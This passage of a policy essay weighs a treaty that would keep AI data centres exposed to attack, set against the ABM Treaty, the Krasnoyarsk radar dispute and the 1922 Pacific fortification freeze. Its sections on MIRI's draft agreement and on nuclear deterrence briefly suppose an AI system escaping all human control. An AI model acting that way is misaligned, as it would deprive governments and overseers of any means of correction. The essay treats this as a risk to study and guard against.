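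With a tenfold speed-up, a bunker would protect the leading project during the six months when its rival had most reason to attack. The rival's own bunkers would protect its data centres but would not help it catch up. Resilient Equilibrium would then rely heavily on the leader's promises, just when the leader had most to gain from breaking them. The Rideout strategy would also be harder to sustain, because the trailing country would have to develop countermeasures to weapons produced by much faster research.

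Protection might still be stabilising if nuclear deterrence survived. James Fearon, a political scientist whose chapter appears in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks it would, because a disarming first strike would be enormously complex and impossible to test beforehand. The defender could use decoys, move its forces at random and keep missile controls off computer networks. Even a nearly perfect missile shield might not stop a bomb smuggled into a port. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state could fall far behind in AI without facing conquest. It would then have less reason to attack a rival's bunker, and might do better to protect its submarines than its data centres.

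Hendrycks and Khoja disagree, since they think superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Fearon's reasons for doubt are strong, but they concern what one government could safely do to another. They do little to reassure a state that fears its rival will lose control of its AI. An AI system that no government controls may have no cities to lose, so the threat of nuclear retaliation may not deter it.

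Leaders will also act on what they believe about AI, whether or not they are right. In the exercise behind RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants' views of the advantage from reaching AGI first affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Mazarr accepts that leaders who expect a sudden and lasting advantage might be tempted to attack. In 2026 he saw little sign that American or Chinese officials thought this way, but he conceded that a single profound threshold could change their minds. Bunkers take years to build, so a government that waited for such a threshold before choosing between exposure and protection would probably decide too late.

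## The case for limiting AI development itself, and the case against any treaty

An exposure limit would leave states free to build superintelligence as long as a rival could still bomb the project. MIRI's Technical Governance Team would rather stop states from building it, and has drafted a treaty to do so. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence until someone can develop it safely, which could take decades. People could keep using today's AI systems. The team considers even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable, and it most fears an AI that escapes everyone's control. The threat of a strike offers little protection against that, since the strike might come too late.

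### What the draft agreement would halt

The draft limits the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as one multiplication. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper threshold is low by current standards. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴, so the ban would have covered both. Scher and colleagues set the threshold cautiously because nobody knows what scale is dangerous. Better algorithms produce more capable models from the same computation, so the draft restricts some AI research too.

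To enforce these limits, governments would first have to find the chips. Under the draft, they would combine supply-chain records, compulsory reporting, intelligence, power-consumption data, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. They would also track new chips from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

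Suppose each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a generous figure for an H100. Sixteen chips would then need about two years to reach the banned threshold but only about a week to reach 10²² operations, so the owner of a small unmonitored cluster could easily evade the approval rule.

Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant on-chip controls. As a by-product, this monitoring would probably leave most large sites exposed to attack by a rival, since their locations would be known and today's big data centres stand above ground.

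But a known site can still be hard to attack. A government could admit inspectors to a bunker for years, then expel them and keep thousands of chips where its rival could not bomb them. A limit on hardening could therefore complement a halt by giving the rival time to respond if the halt broke down.

The draft's main difficulty is enforcement against the strongest states. Scher and colleagues would offer reluctant countries security and access to AI infrastructure, and use economic sanctions if that was not enough. They believe that a sufficiently worried coalition led by the United States and China could suppress dangerous development elsewhere. The coalition would need to do so, because they estimate that if only those two countries halted, a third would overtake them within perhaps a couple of years. But neither leader could easily suppress the other. If one restarted its largest training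 runs, the other would probably fall back on the threats of sabotage that the agreement was meant to replace.

Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would give up the American lead in AI, that inspections might leak sensitive information and that the political will for it does not yet exist. An exposure limit requires much less and may be easier to check, but it also does much less to reduce the danger they worry about, because training continues until someone decides to attack.

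### Why some strategists reject any treaty

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Virginia, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) take the view that the United States should sign neither agreement. They argue that arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, and that applying this method to AI is a "category error". The same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign, with no change in inventory for an inspector to find. They say the real competition is over computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity, none of which suits inspections or caps. According to a note at the end, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument from a conversation with one of them, and they edited it.

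This is a good objection to a treaty about what AI may be used for. It has less force against an exposure limit, which regulates buildings, because whether a building is hardened doesn't depend on the model running inside. The MIRI draft relies on counting chips, which is harder than finding bunkers but easier than judging software. Dodge and Hochberg's policy also depends on knowing where chips go, because they want strict export controls that reach even "the chips already in the wild". They describe how badly such controls leak at present. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. These leaks are a problem for both the MIRI draft and export controls.

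Dodge and Hochberg also expect China to cheat. In their view, American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own side did not. They compare this with Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's record in nuclear arms control. This imbalance might matter less for an exposure limit than for most agreements, because it is difficult to bury a gigawatt campus unnoticed. But a small hidden site would be a better way to cheat, and a secretive state could probably build one more easily than a country where private firms apply for permits in public.

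Finally, they argue that China wants a slowdown because it trails in AI models and hardware. They say China would gain if everyone else slowed down while it sped up. Scher and colleagues accept part of this, admitting that their agreement gives up the American lead. An exposure limit slows nobody directly, but the leader would still give up its chance of a decisive victory.

Dodge and Hochberg prefer that the United States move as fast as possible and deny China chips, manufacturing tools and talent. They cite estimates that the West's control of these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. If taken literally, a five-year half-life would leave a quarter of the advantage after a decade, so their policy also has a time limit.

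Fujimoto and Benz (2026) read the history more favourably in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, crediting nuclear agreements with restraining missile defences, cutting warheads and eliminating whole classes of weapons. But they consider arms control unprepared for AI, because private companies develop it and it changes faster than diplomats negotiate. They accept that the time for AI arms control "may not be now". In the meantime they suggest confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. The nuclear precedent has also weakened, since New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

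### Whether a state that might strike would accept exposure

Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, wants the United States to prepare to stop China from developing AGI. In *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, he recommends an exercise to test "when and how the United States might intervene". He also recommends preparing to steal the technology if China gets it first, and opening diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI.

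Some headlines, such as TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, made this sound like a plan to attack. But the article quotes Stokes describing missiles and bombs as the final option, with the most escalation risk. He thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. According to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, he also wrote that conventional munitions can destroy data centres, which is true only while they remain within reach.

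A government that took this option seriously would have a reason to want Chinese sites exposed, but a mutual limit would expose its own sites too. Washington would do best if only Chinese sites were exposed. It would therefore accept a mutual limit only if it expected both countries to protect their sites otherwise, and valued its ability to strike more than its own safety from attack. Beijing could reason the same way. Each may therefore put off signing in the early years, when an agreement would require the least sacrifice, hoping to keep its options open while the other stays vulnerable.

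American pressure to protect AI infrastructure is growing. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for at least $500 billion more in computing capacity by 2030 and $2 billion in cyber and physical defences. Defense.info describes extending the thinking behind Golden Dome, the American missile-defence initiative, to AI data centres as a logical next step that the Pentagon has not yet taken. Iran's strikes on data centres strengthen both arguments. Its drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East on 1 March 2026, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026).

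Stokes shares some of Mazarr's doubts that AGI would bring a sudden, decisive advantage. He argues that a country with AGI would still need to turn it into wealth and power. He also argues that AGI's arrival may not be a single event and may not be observable, which would leave Washington unsure when to strike.

### Who would give up more

Equal rules would affect unequal countries differently. The United States has a large advantage in computing. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts 2026 spending on computing clusters by the biggest US technology companies at about $670 billion, compared with almost $1 trillion for data centres worldwide. As an invented example, suppose country A has 100 units of compute spread evenly over ten campuses, and country B has 20 units on two.

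| Situation | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| The rival destroys two campuses | Loses 20 of 100 units | Loses all 20 units |
| Each may hide 20 per cent of its compute | Hides 20 units | Hides 4 units |
| Each may hide 4 units | Hides 4 per cent | Hides 20 per cent |

A's size protects it even when all its sites are exposed, so B would find an equal ban on hardening unfair and might ask to protect one of its two campuses. An allowance for undeclared compute raises the same problem. A percentage would let A hide as much compute as B owns, while a fixed amount would let B hide a much larger share of its industry than A could.

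The advantage reverses if the attacker wants only to stop one project at its main campus. A, the leading country, has more to lose from such an attack because its project was more likely to succeed. Under the agreement, B gives up a smaller chance of winning and gains some insurance against A's victory. A would therefore have good reason to refuse the agreement, even though its industry is safer than B's.

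The bargain is also unequal if one side has better air defences. Suppose A's defences stop 80 per cent of incoming missiles and B's stop 30 per cent, and that one hit disables a campus. If each side fires four missiles at the other's campus, the chance that at least one gets through is 59 per cent for A's campus (1 − 0.8⁴) and 99 per cent for B's (1 − 0.3⁴). A ban on defending data centres would therefore make A's campus much less safe but barely change the risk to B's. Against twenty missiles, though, even A's campus would have only about a 1 per cent chance of surviving, so A gives up much safety only if it expects small attacks. A might also keep a nationwide missile defence that covered its data centres. B would then want to limit that system too, which would make the treaty much broader.

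Experience of building underground matters most if the agreement fails. Suppose B can bury a campus in two years and A needs four. By signing, B gives up protection it could have had sooner than A, but it keeps its engineers. If both countries start digging on the day the agreement collapses, A will spend two years with its sites exposed and B's out of reach. A would probably want early notice of digging, or a limit on tunnels that B could convert. B might reply that its tunnels serve other military purposes.

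Negotiators could try to trade one advantage for another, for example by letting the country with less compute keep some air defences. But they would first have to agree on what each concession was worth, and each government would have an incentive to exaggerate what it was giving up.

### What the United States and China are discussing

So far the two governments have discussed easier subjects. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month they agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

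*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, describing the agenda on 10 November, expected the US and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, by Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor it.

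The two sides set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether the meeting took place. The agenda officials have publicly described does not appear to include where AI sites are or how their owners protect them. Treasury and trade officials lead the dialogue, but an exposure limit would need defence ministries to negotiate over bunkers and air defences.

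The political mood favours narrow agreements at most. After Shenzhen, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but added that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's abbreviation for superintelligence, according to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026). Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The governments might still agree to a confidence-building measure of the kind Fujimoto and Benz suggest. For instance, they could extend the incident channel to include advance notice of large excavations at data centres, which would not commit either of them to leaving anything exposed.

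## What the ABM Treaty limited and whether its logic carries over

An exposure limit would go further than advance notice of large excavations, and its supporters look to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 as a precedent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites the treaty in support of its "formal understandings" against fortifying AI projects. But the treaty did not restrict much of what an exposure limit would cover, and historians disagree about why the United States and the Soviet Union signed it.

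### What the two sides gave up

Article I of the 1972 treaty barred each party from defending its whole territory against long-range ballistic missiles and from building "a base for such a defense". Without the second ban, a state could have put most of a national system in place and added the interceptors later.

Each side could still defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Each area had a radius of 150 kilometres and could hold up to 100 interceptors. The *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements Regarding the Treaty* (1972) required the centres of each side's two areas to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart, so that the areas could not merge into a regional defence. A 1974 protocol limited each side to one area. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow, and the United States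 kept a site near Grand Forks, North Dakota, which Congress soon closed.

Other clauses blocked the ways a small defence could quickly become a large one. The parties could not develop, test or deploy rapidly reloading launchers, or defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. They also could not give anti-aircraft missiles the ability to stop ballistic missiles.

The rules on radars were the most intricate, because a state with too many large radars would be well placed to break out of the treaty. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country and face outward, where they could detect an incoming attack but do little to guide interceptors defending the interior. The parties also limited most other large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, to three million watt-square metres, calculated as average power multiplied by antenna area. A radar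 emitting an average of 100,000 watts through a 30-square-metre antenna would reach the limit. Radars for tracking objects in space were exempt, which later caused trouble.

Each side checked the other's compliance using its own "national technical means", chiefly satellites, without inspectors. Each promised not to interfere with the other's means or defeat them through deliberate concealment, though neither had to change its existing construction practices. The two governments took disputes to a Standing Consultative Commission. According to an official American commentary published with the treaty text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, whenever the United States complained there, the Soviet activity stopped or further information eased the concern.

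### Why defence seemed dangerous

Each superpower counted on being able to retaliate against the other's cities, so defending a city could seem threatening. Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, told members of Congress in June 1972 that limits on defence would reduce the incentive to keep deploying offensive weapons. Burr (2001) explains in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* that nationwide defences would have pushed each side to add missiles and warheads to get through them, and then more defences to stop the new missiles.

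A hypothetical example shows how strong this pressure could be. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads, expects a surprise attack to destroy 80 per cent of them, and believes that landing the remaining 200 on the attacker would be enough to deter the attack. If its rival then builds 300 perfect interceptors, none of the 200 gets through. To land 200 again, the country needs 500 survivors, so it must start with 2,500 warheads. It has to add 1,500 warheads, five for every interceptor, and its rival then faces a much larger force.

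The interceptors would also make a crisis more dangerous, because their owner would gain more by attacking first. They could not stop 1,000 warheads, but they could stop the 200 an enemy had left after a first strike. Cameron (2025), in *Negotiating Primacy*, traces this reasoning to a 1961 book by Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin. They thought arms control could limit such defences, but they also wanted it to encourage weapons that could survive an attack through stealth or protection.

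The treaty restrained the race in defences but did not stop the race in warheads. An interim agreement signed with it capped missile launchers but not the warheads on each missile. The United States had begun deploying missiles with several warheads each in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed in 1974. The extra warheads made attacks on silos more practical, and Schelling recognised that the cap on launchers made this problem worse.

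Supporters could point to later cuts in nuclear forces as a benefit of the treaty. *Foundation for the Future*, a book defending the treaty, calls limits on defence the essential base for such cuts. It appeared as the two sides neared agreement on START, which reduced their long-range nuclear forces. Podvig (2000) recounts in *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* that when the Soviet Union signed START in 1991, it declared that the agreement would remain viable only if both sides complied with the ABM Treaty. Moscow evidently saw a connection, but the Cold War was ending and the cuts may have had other causes.

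### Whether Moscow accepted mutual vulnerability

Soviet negotiators proposed the ban on territorial defence in late 1971. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told Kissinger that this was evidence that Moscow accepted the "theory of mutual deterrence". Burr reports that Smith's delegation also thought the Soviets might be offering a broad promise in order to avoid the specific limits that the Americans wanted on radars and future weapons.

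Cameron gives more weight to technology. By October 1967, a Soviet scientific committee had concluded that Avrora, a planned national missile defence, was infeasible. Two years later Moscow still saw no prospect of a successful large-scale system. Since it could not build one, it was better off with an agreement that restrained the Americans. Some Soviet specialists did believe in deterrence. Yuri Mozzhorin, who ran a missile research institute, recalled telling Leonid Brezhnev that only a guaranteed retaliatory strike would ensure peace, but he was arguing for stronger missile silos, not for leaving cities open to attack.

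American motives were also mixed. Nixon was privately sceptical of stability through mutual vulnerability. In 1969 Kissinger advised him that a complete ban on missile defences was "probably not in our interest", because it would improve the Soviet ability to retaliate. But Congress was reluctant to pay for the American system, so Nixon was partly trading away something he might not have got. The system might not have protected much either. National Security Council staff reported in 1971 that, against the worst threat they projected for 1979, four defended sites would save only about ten more missiles than no defence.

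*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) points out that historians have few Soviet documents to settle the matter. It also warns against treating negotiations as proof of cooperation, since states often use them to compete. H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11* discusses a stronger version of this view from the scholar Brendan Green, who argues that the superpowers kept competing because nuclear stalemate was fragile and an advantage was still worth having. Hawks at the time doubted that Moscow had changed its mind at all. Fisher (1989), in *What If Moscow Has Its Own SDI?*, claimed that the Soviet Union barely slowed its work on defences after 1972.

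An exposure limit is still possible if the sceptical history is right, because that history suggests that rivals can sign an agreement without sharing a theory of deterrence. It may be enough that each doubts its own protection will work and fears that the other's might. Bunkers may give rivals a similar reason to agree today. Hendrycks and colleagues say that burying a leading data centre could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. But an agreement made for this reason would weaken as protection became cheaper or more effective. American interest in missile defence revived in the 1980s, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

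### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In 1983 the United States found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. According to *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, a press report from the period, it pointed north-east and was more than 450 miles from the nearest border, with Mongolia. If it was an early-warning radar, the ABM Treaty did not allow it to be there or to face that way. The Reagan administration called it "almost certainly" a violation, and some observers thought it was part of a nationwide missile defence.

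Moscow replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the agreed statements allowed. Photographs could show outsiders where it stood and which way it faced, but not what it was for. An internal Soviet note of December 1986 conceded that the antenna's orientation contradicted the treaty, but Soviet officials were still giving the Americans the space-tracking explanation.

The radar was for early warning, and the Soviets chose its site for convenience and to save money, as Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told US Secretary of State James Baker in September 1989 (Arms Control Wonk, 2019). By then, suspicion about the radar had strengthened the case in Washington for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's missile-defence programme, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow*.

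Before this confession, Moscow had offered in 1988 to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. Shevardnadze also suggested turning the site into an international space centre, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Washington insisted on demolition. A meeting in Geneva broke up that year, and the United States declared that new nuclear agreements would be "impossible" while the radar stood. It also considered declaring a material breach, which would have given it legal grounds to abandon the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* thought the quarrel had become a matter of "face".

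Mikhail Gorbachev dropped the conditions in September 1989. The next month Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the Siberian radar was "an open violation", as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported. He also said the admission gave Moscow the right to demand answers about American radars in Greenland and England. The Soviets began dismantling the station around May 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

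The siting rule partly worked. The United States found the radar before it was finished, and the rule was clear enough that prominent American supporters of arms control, including Gerard Smith, publicly criticised Moscow. The Soviet Union gave way because it wanted START. But nearly seven years passed between the discovery and the start of dismantling. The delay was tolerable because an unfinished radar could not help intercept missiles. In seven years, a buried data centre could train many generations of AI models. An exposure limit would need a quicker remedy, perhaps a rule that building stops while the parties argue. It should also avoid exemptions based on purpose, such as one for "commercial" underground data centres.

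The treaty's provision on future technology was less clear. When the Americans proposed an article on defences that did not yet exist, a Soviet negotiator objected to "prohibiting something unknown". The two sides compromised on an agreed statement that future systems "based on other physical principles" would be subject to discussion and agreement. In 1985 the Reagan administration used this wording to argue that it could develop and test such systems, including weapons in space, until the parties agreed on limits. Under the traditional reading, it could not do so until they agreed to allow it. Podvig credits the US Senate more than Soviet protests with defeating the new interpretation. Similar arguments would arise over an exposure limit if a new kind of chip or training method let developers do without the large campuses the limit covered.

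### Four tests of the analogy

The ABM Treaty left each side's society exposed to attack but let each side protect the weapons it would use to retaliate. From 1974 the Soviet Union put its new missiles in much stronger silos. By 1980, according to American estimates that Cameron cites, the United States had half its strategic warheads on submarines, while the Soviet Union had 20 per cent of its own at sea and 75 per cent on ICBMs. Limits on hardening and concealing compute would leave a strategic asset itself open to attack, so the treaty's logic does not carry over in this respect.

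The Cold War experience with exposed strategic assets is not encouraging. By 1979 only about 300 Soviet ICBMs would have survived an American first strike, and Soviet leaders worried that the United States was preparing to win a nuclear war or coerce them in a crisis. Americans had a similar fear about their own silos. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) describes how this fear opened the way for new missiles and eventually the Strategic Defense Initiative, although some experts doubted that Moscow could exploit the supposed vulnerability. The comparison has limits, because a government can fire a threatened missile before losing it but can't do that with a data centre. The AI powers would also keep their nuclear forces, which would make the exposure of their data centres less frightening.

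The ABM Treaty limited systems for stopping strategic missiles in flight. It did not stop either side from burying command posts, sheltering its population or defending cities against aircraft. It is therefore a fair precedent for limiting interceptors around a data centre, but not for banning bunkers that protect one. In 1970 the United States objected to placing more anti-aircraft missiles around Soviet early-warning radars. This was the closest either side came to asking the other to leave a particular building undefended, and it remained a unilateral statement.

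The ABM Treaty is a closer precedent for limits on concealing compute than for limits on hardening it. The treaty required each side to leave certain things visible to satellites, and an AI agreement would have to do the same. But the treaty banned concealment only where it hindered checks on missile defences, so submarines could stay hidden. A rule requiring states to reveal their most important AI projects would go much further.

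A government that left its cities undefended gave up no chance of victory and could still seek an advantage elsewhere. Cameron argues that the United States did this in the START talks, using the language of stability to cut the Soviet missiles it feared most while leaving its own advanced weapons relatively unrestricted. An exposure limit on AI projects would leave the leader's best chance of dominance open to attack by its rival, so the leader would have more reason to refuse the limit or cheat.

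The ABM Treaty is a partial precedent. A nationwide missile defence combined with a first strike might have brought dominance, as advanced AI might, and both sides gave it up. But the treaty banned the dangerous system itself, while an exposure limit would let states keep building AI and ban only its protection from attack.

Exposed cities were fairly safe while each side could respond to an attack by destroying the attacker's cities. A state could, however, attack a data centre without bringing about its own destruction. Hendrycks and colleagues want large data centres built far from cities so that an attack would spare civilians, but this also makes an attack easier to contemplate.

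The analogy is stronger for missiles than for cyberattacks, because a missile strike on a nuclear power's homeland could still end in catastrophe. But this only partly helps the case for exposure, because a threat to strike is less believable when the attacker expects catastrophic retaliation, and so does less to restrain the other side's AI project. The threat is more believable if the attacker expects mild retaliation, but then the attacker is also more likely to strike. The ABM Treaty avoided this dilemma because it did not depend on either side being willing to attack first.

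### What survives

The treaty supports the claims that protection can alarm a rival and that two hostile governments can agree to forgo some of it. It gives little support to the claim that leaving AI projects exposed would keep the peace, because what is exposed and what threatens it are both different.

The treaty is more useful as a guide to drafting. It regulated large, visible things that were slow to build, such as radars, and set limits on location and size that satellites could help to check. It also allowed a small number of defended sites. An exposure limit could similarly let each side bury one facility with a low cap on its power supply. A government could then protect its military computing but could not hide a leading AI project underground.

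## The 1922 freeze on fortifying Pacific bases

In Article XIX of the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, the United States, the British Empire and Japan promised to stop strengthening their bases and coastal defences across much of the Pacific. The freeze ended with the rest of the treaty on 31 December 1936, almost five years before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. The later ABM Treaty, by contrast, let both superpowers strengthen their silos and bury their command posts.

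### The places it covered

The treaty text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), preserved "the status quo at the time of the signing" in listed territories. The three powers could not build new fortifications or naval bases there, enlarge facilities for repairing and maintaining warships, or add to coast defences. They could still repair and replace worn-out weapons and equipment, as was customary in peacetime.

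| Power | Frozen | Free to fortify |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Guam, the Philippines, Wake, the Aleutians and most other Pacific island possessions | Hawaii, and islands near the coasts of the United States, mainland Alaska and the Panama Canal Zone |
| British Empire | Hong Kong, and most island possessions in the Pacific east of 110° east | Singapore, Australia and its territories, New Zealand, and islands near the Canadian coast |
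| Japan | The Kuriles, the Bonins, Amami-Oshima, the Ryukyus, Formosa (now Taiwan) and the Pescadores | The main Japanese islands |

The British line at 110° east left out Singapore, which lies to its west, so Britain remained free to build a large naval base there. The Ashburton Guardian's *Powers and the Pacific* (1936) describes Singapore as expressly excluded.

### What Japan received for a smaller fleet

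The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, had opened the conference by proposing a 5:5:3 ratio in capital ships, the largest gun-armed warships. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000, or 60 per cent as much. Japan had wanted 70 per cent.

According to conference minutes that a State Department official read aloud at a meeting in 1936, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the head of the Japanese delegation, needed a way to justify the 60 per cent ratio to his own public. He had noticed that news of fortifications on American islands caused alarm in Japan. He asked the United States not to strengthen Guam, the Philippines or Hawaii, and offered to leave Formosa, the Pescadores and Oshima unfortified in return.

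Hughes had doubted that Americans would give up the right to fortify their own possessions. He suggested instead that each country notify the other before fortifying, which would allow the other to abandon the naval limits. He also distinguished a base that might support an attack from fortifications meant only for defence. The final article restricted both, but it exempted Hawaii, and Hughes accepted it only as part of a wider settlement.

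The historian Roger Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, explains why the trade made military sense for Japan. An American fleet crossing the Pacific would be weaker if it had nowhere to replenish on the way. A fleet that could steam 8,000 miles on one load of fuel could reach the Philippines, roughly 4,700 miles from Hawaii, but could not return without refuelling. From a base on Guam, about 1,500 miles from the Philippines, it could make the round trip and still have fuel for 5,000 miles of fighting. A damaged battleship could also use Guam's docks instead of returning to Hawaii.

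If the lack of bases kept one American capital ship in three out of a battle near Japan, the Americans would bring 350,000 tons, and Japan's 315,000 would be 90 per cent as much. If the freeze kept away more than about one American ship in seven (1 − 0.6 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.14), Japan would be better off than with the 70 per cent ratio it had asked for. This assumes that the United States would otherwise have built the bases, which is far from certain.

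### Why data centres are different

The freeze made attack harder because a fortified base near a rival's waters is partly a means of attack. Guns and walls on Guam would have protected the docks and fuel that an American fleet needed to reach Japan. An exposure limit would do almost the reverse, since it would remove protection from a site at home and make it easier to attack. The nearest modern equivalent of Article XIX might be a ban on keeping missiles, drones or hidden malicious code within reach of a rival's data centres. That ban would fit better with Mazarr's pledge not to attack than with the case for exposure.

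The freeze directly limited what a fleet could do, whereas leaving a data centre exposed restrains its owner only through the rival's threat to bomb it. The data centre can train the same model with or without a bunker. This difference weakens one argument that supporters of exposure could make in reply, which is that an advanced AI project is itself a means of attack, so leaving it exposed restrains its owner much as an unfortified Guam restrained the American navy.

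Article XIX left some territory open to attack, including Guam and the Philippines. The United States could lose both and keep fighting from Hawaii and its own coast, which it remained free to fortify. According to Dingman, American delegates went to another naval conference in 1927 fearing that Japan would try to extend the limits to Hawaii and the Panama Canal. Governments may therefore agree to leave outposts exposed but refuse to expose anything they consider essential.

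For AI, the equivalent of the Pacific bases would be campuses in other countries, such as the one in the United Arab Emirates. A limit on only those campuses would probably be easier to agree on, but would achieve little, because each power could keep its leading project in a bunker at home.

### How anyone could tell whether Japan complied

The treaty required each power to report which capital ships and aircraft carriers it was replacing, and the keel-laying dates, tonnage and dimensions of the new ones. It required no reports about bases and gave nobody the right to inspect them.

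Japan may have left Formosa, at least, much as it was. In early 1936 a British diplomat, Robert Craigie, warned the Americans that fortifying Hong Kong would give Japan a pretext to fortify Formosa. The warning makes little sense if the British government believed Japan had already fortified Formosa, though this is only indirect evidence.

Western suspicion centred on islands that Article XIX did not list. Japan had taken the Marianas, Carolines, Marshalls and Palaus from Germany and governed them under a League of Nations mandate. Article 4 of the mandate (Habele Institute copy) banned military and naval bases and fortifications there. Japan left the League in 1935 and then kept most foreign visitors out of the islands. *Japan's Island Wall*, published in The Spectator in January 1936, left open whether Japan had fortified them. The secrecy itself fed Western fears of island strongholds,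 according to *British Naval Heritage in Micronesia*.

After the war, American researchers could read Japanese records and question Japanese officers. *Japanese Defenses in the Marshalls*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, describes considerable construction in Japan's island possessions from 1934 to 1941, including runways, aircraft ramps, wireless stations and lighthouses. A Japanese naval captain who had worked on it testified that it mainly provided "cultural and industrial facilities", but the official historians thought Japan had disguised military projects. In 1940, for example, its navy set aside about 4.6 million yen, then a little over $1 million, for lighthouses. The authorised items included barracks, ammunition stores and command posts, but no towers, searchlights or foghorns.

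The chapter concludes that Japan broke both the mandate and the Washington treaty. The first charge is well supported, since Japan was plainly fortifying the islands as fast as it could from 1940. The second is doubtful, because the treaty had ended three years earlier and had never listed these islands. Any breach of the freeze would have had to happen before 1937, and the surviving evidence from that period is much more ambiguous.

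Satellites would now reveal new runways quickly, even if their owner barred visitors. They would be less useful for determining whether a runway was for mail planes or bombers. The Krasnoyarsk radar later posed much the same problem. The islands also lend some support to limits on concealment, because Japan's secrecy alarmed other governments several years before the clearest evidence of large-scale fortification.

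### How the freeze ended

The freeze ended because of a dispute over fleet sizes. Many Japanese admirals had never accepted the 60 per cent ratio, and by the mid-1930s they had sidelined the treaty's supporters within the navy. Japan demanded equality with Britain and the United States. In December 1934 it gave the two years' notice that the treaty required, and under Article XXIII one power's notice ended the agreement for all five. Japan's delegates walked out of further talks in London on 15 January 1936.

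Linking the freeze to the ship ratio made the 1922 bargain possible, but it also meant that the freeze could not outlast the ratio. Similarly, if negotiators won a reluctant state's consent to an exposure limit with concessions on chips or trade, a later dispute over those concessions might end the limit even if both sides still wanted it.

Britain tried to save Article XIX in September 1936 by proposing to renew it separately, amended to let the parties modernise and extend existing fortifications. Norman Davis, who had represented the United States at the London talks, called the fortification clause "merely a link in a chain" that Japan had already broken in several places. He also distrusted British motives. Craigie had earlier said that renewal would help Britain resist pressure to fortify Hong Kong, but the new proposal seemed designed to let Britain fortify it.

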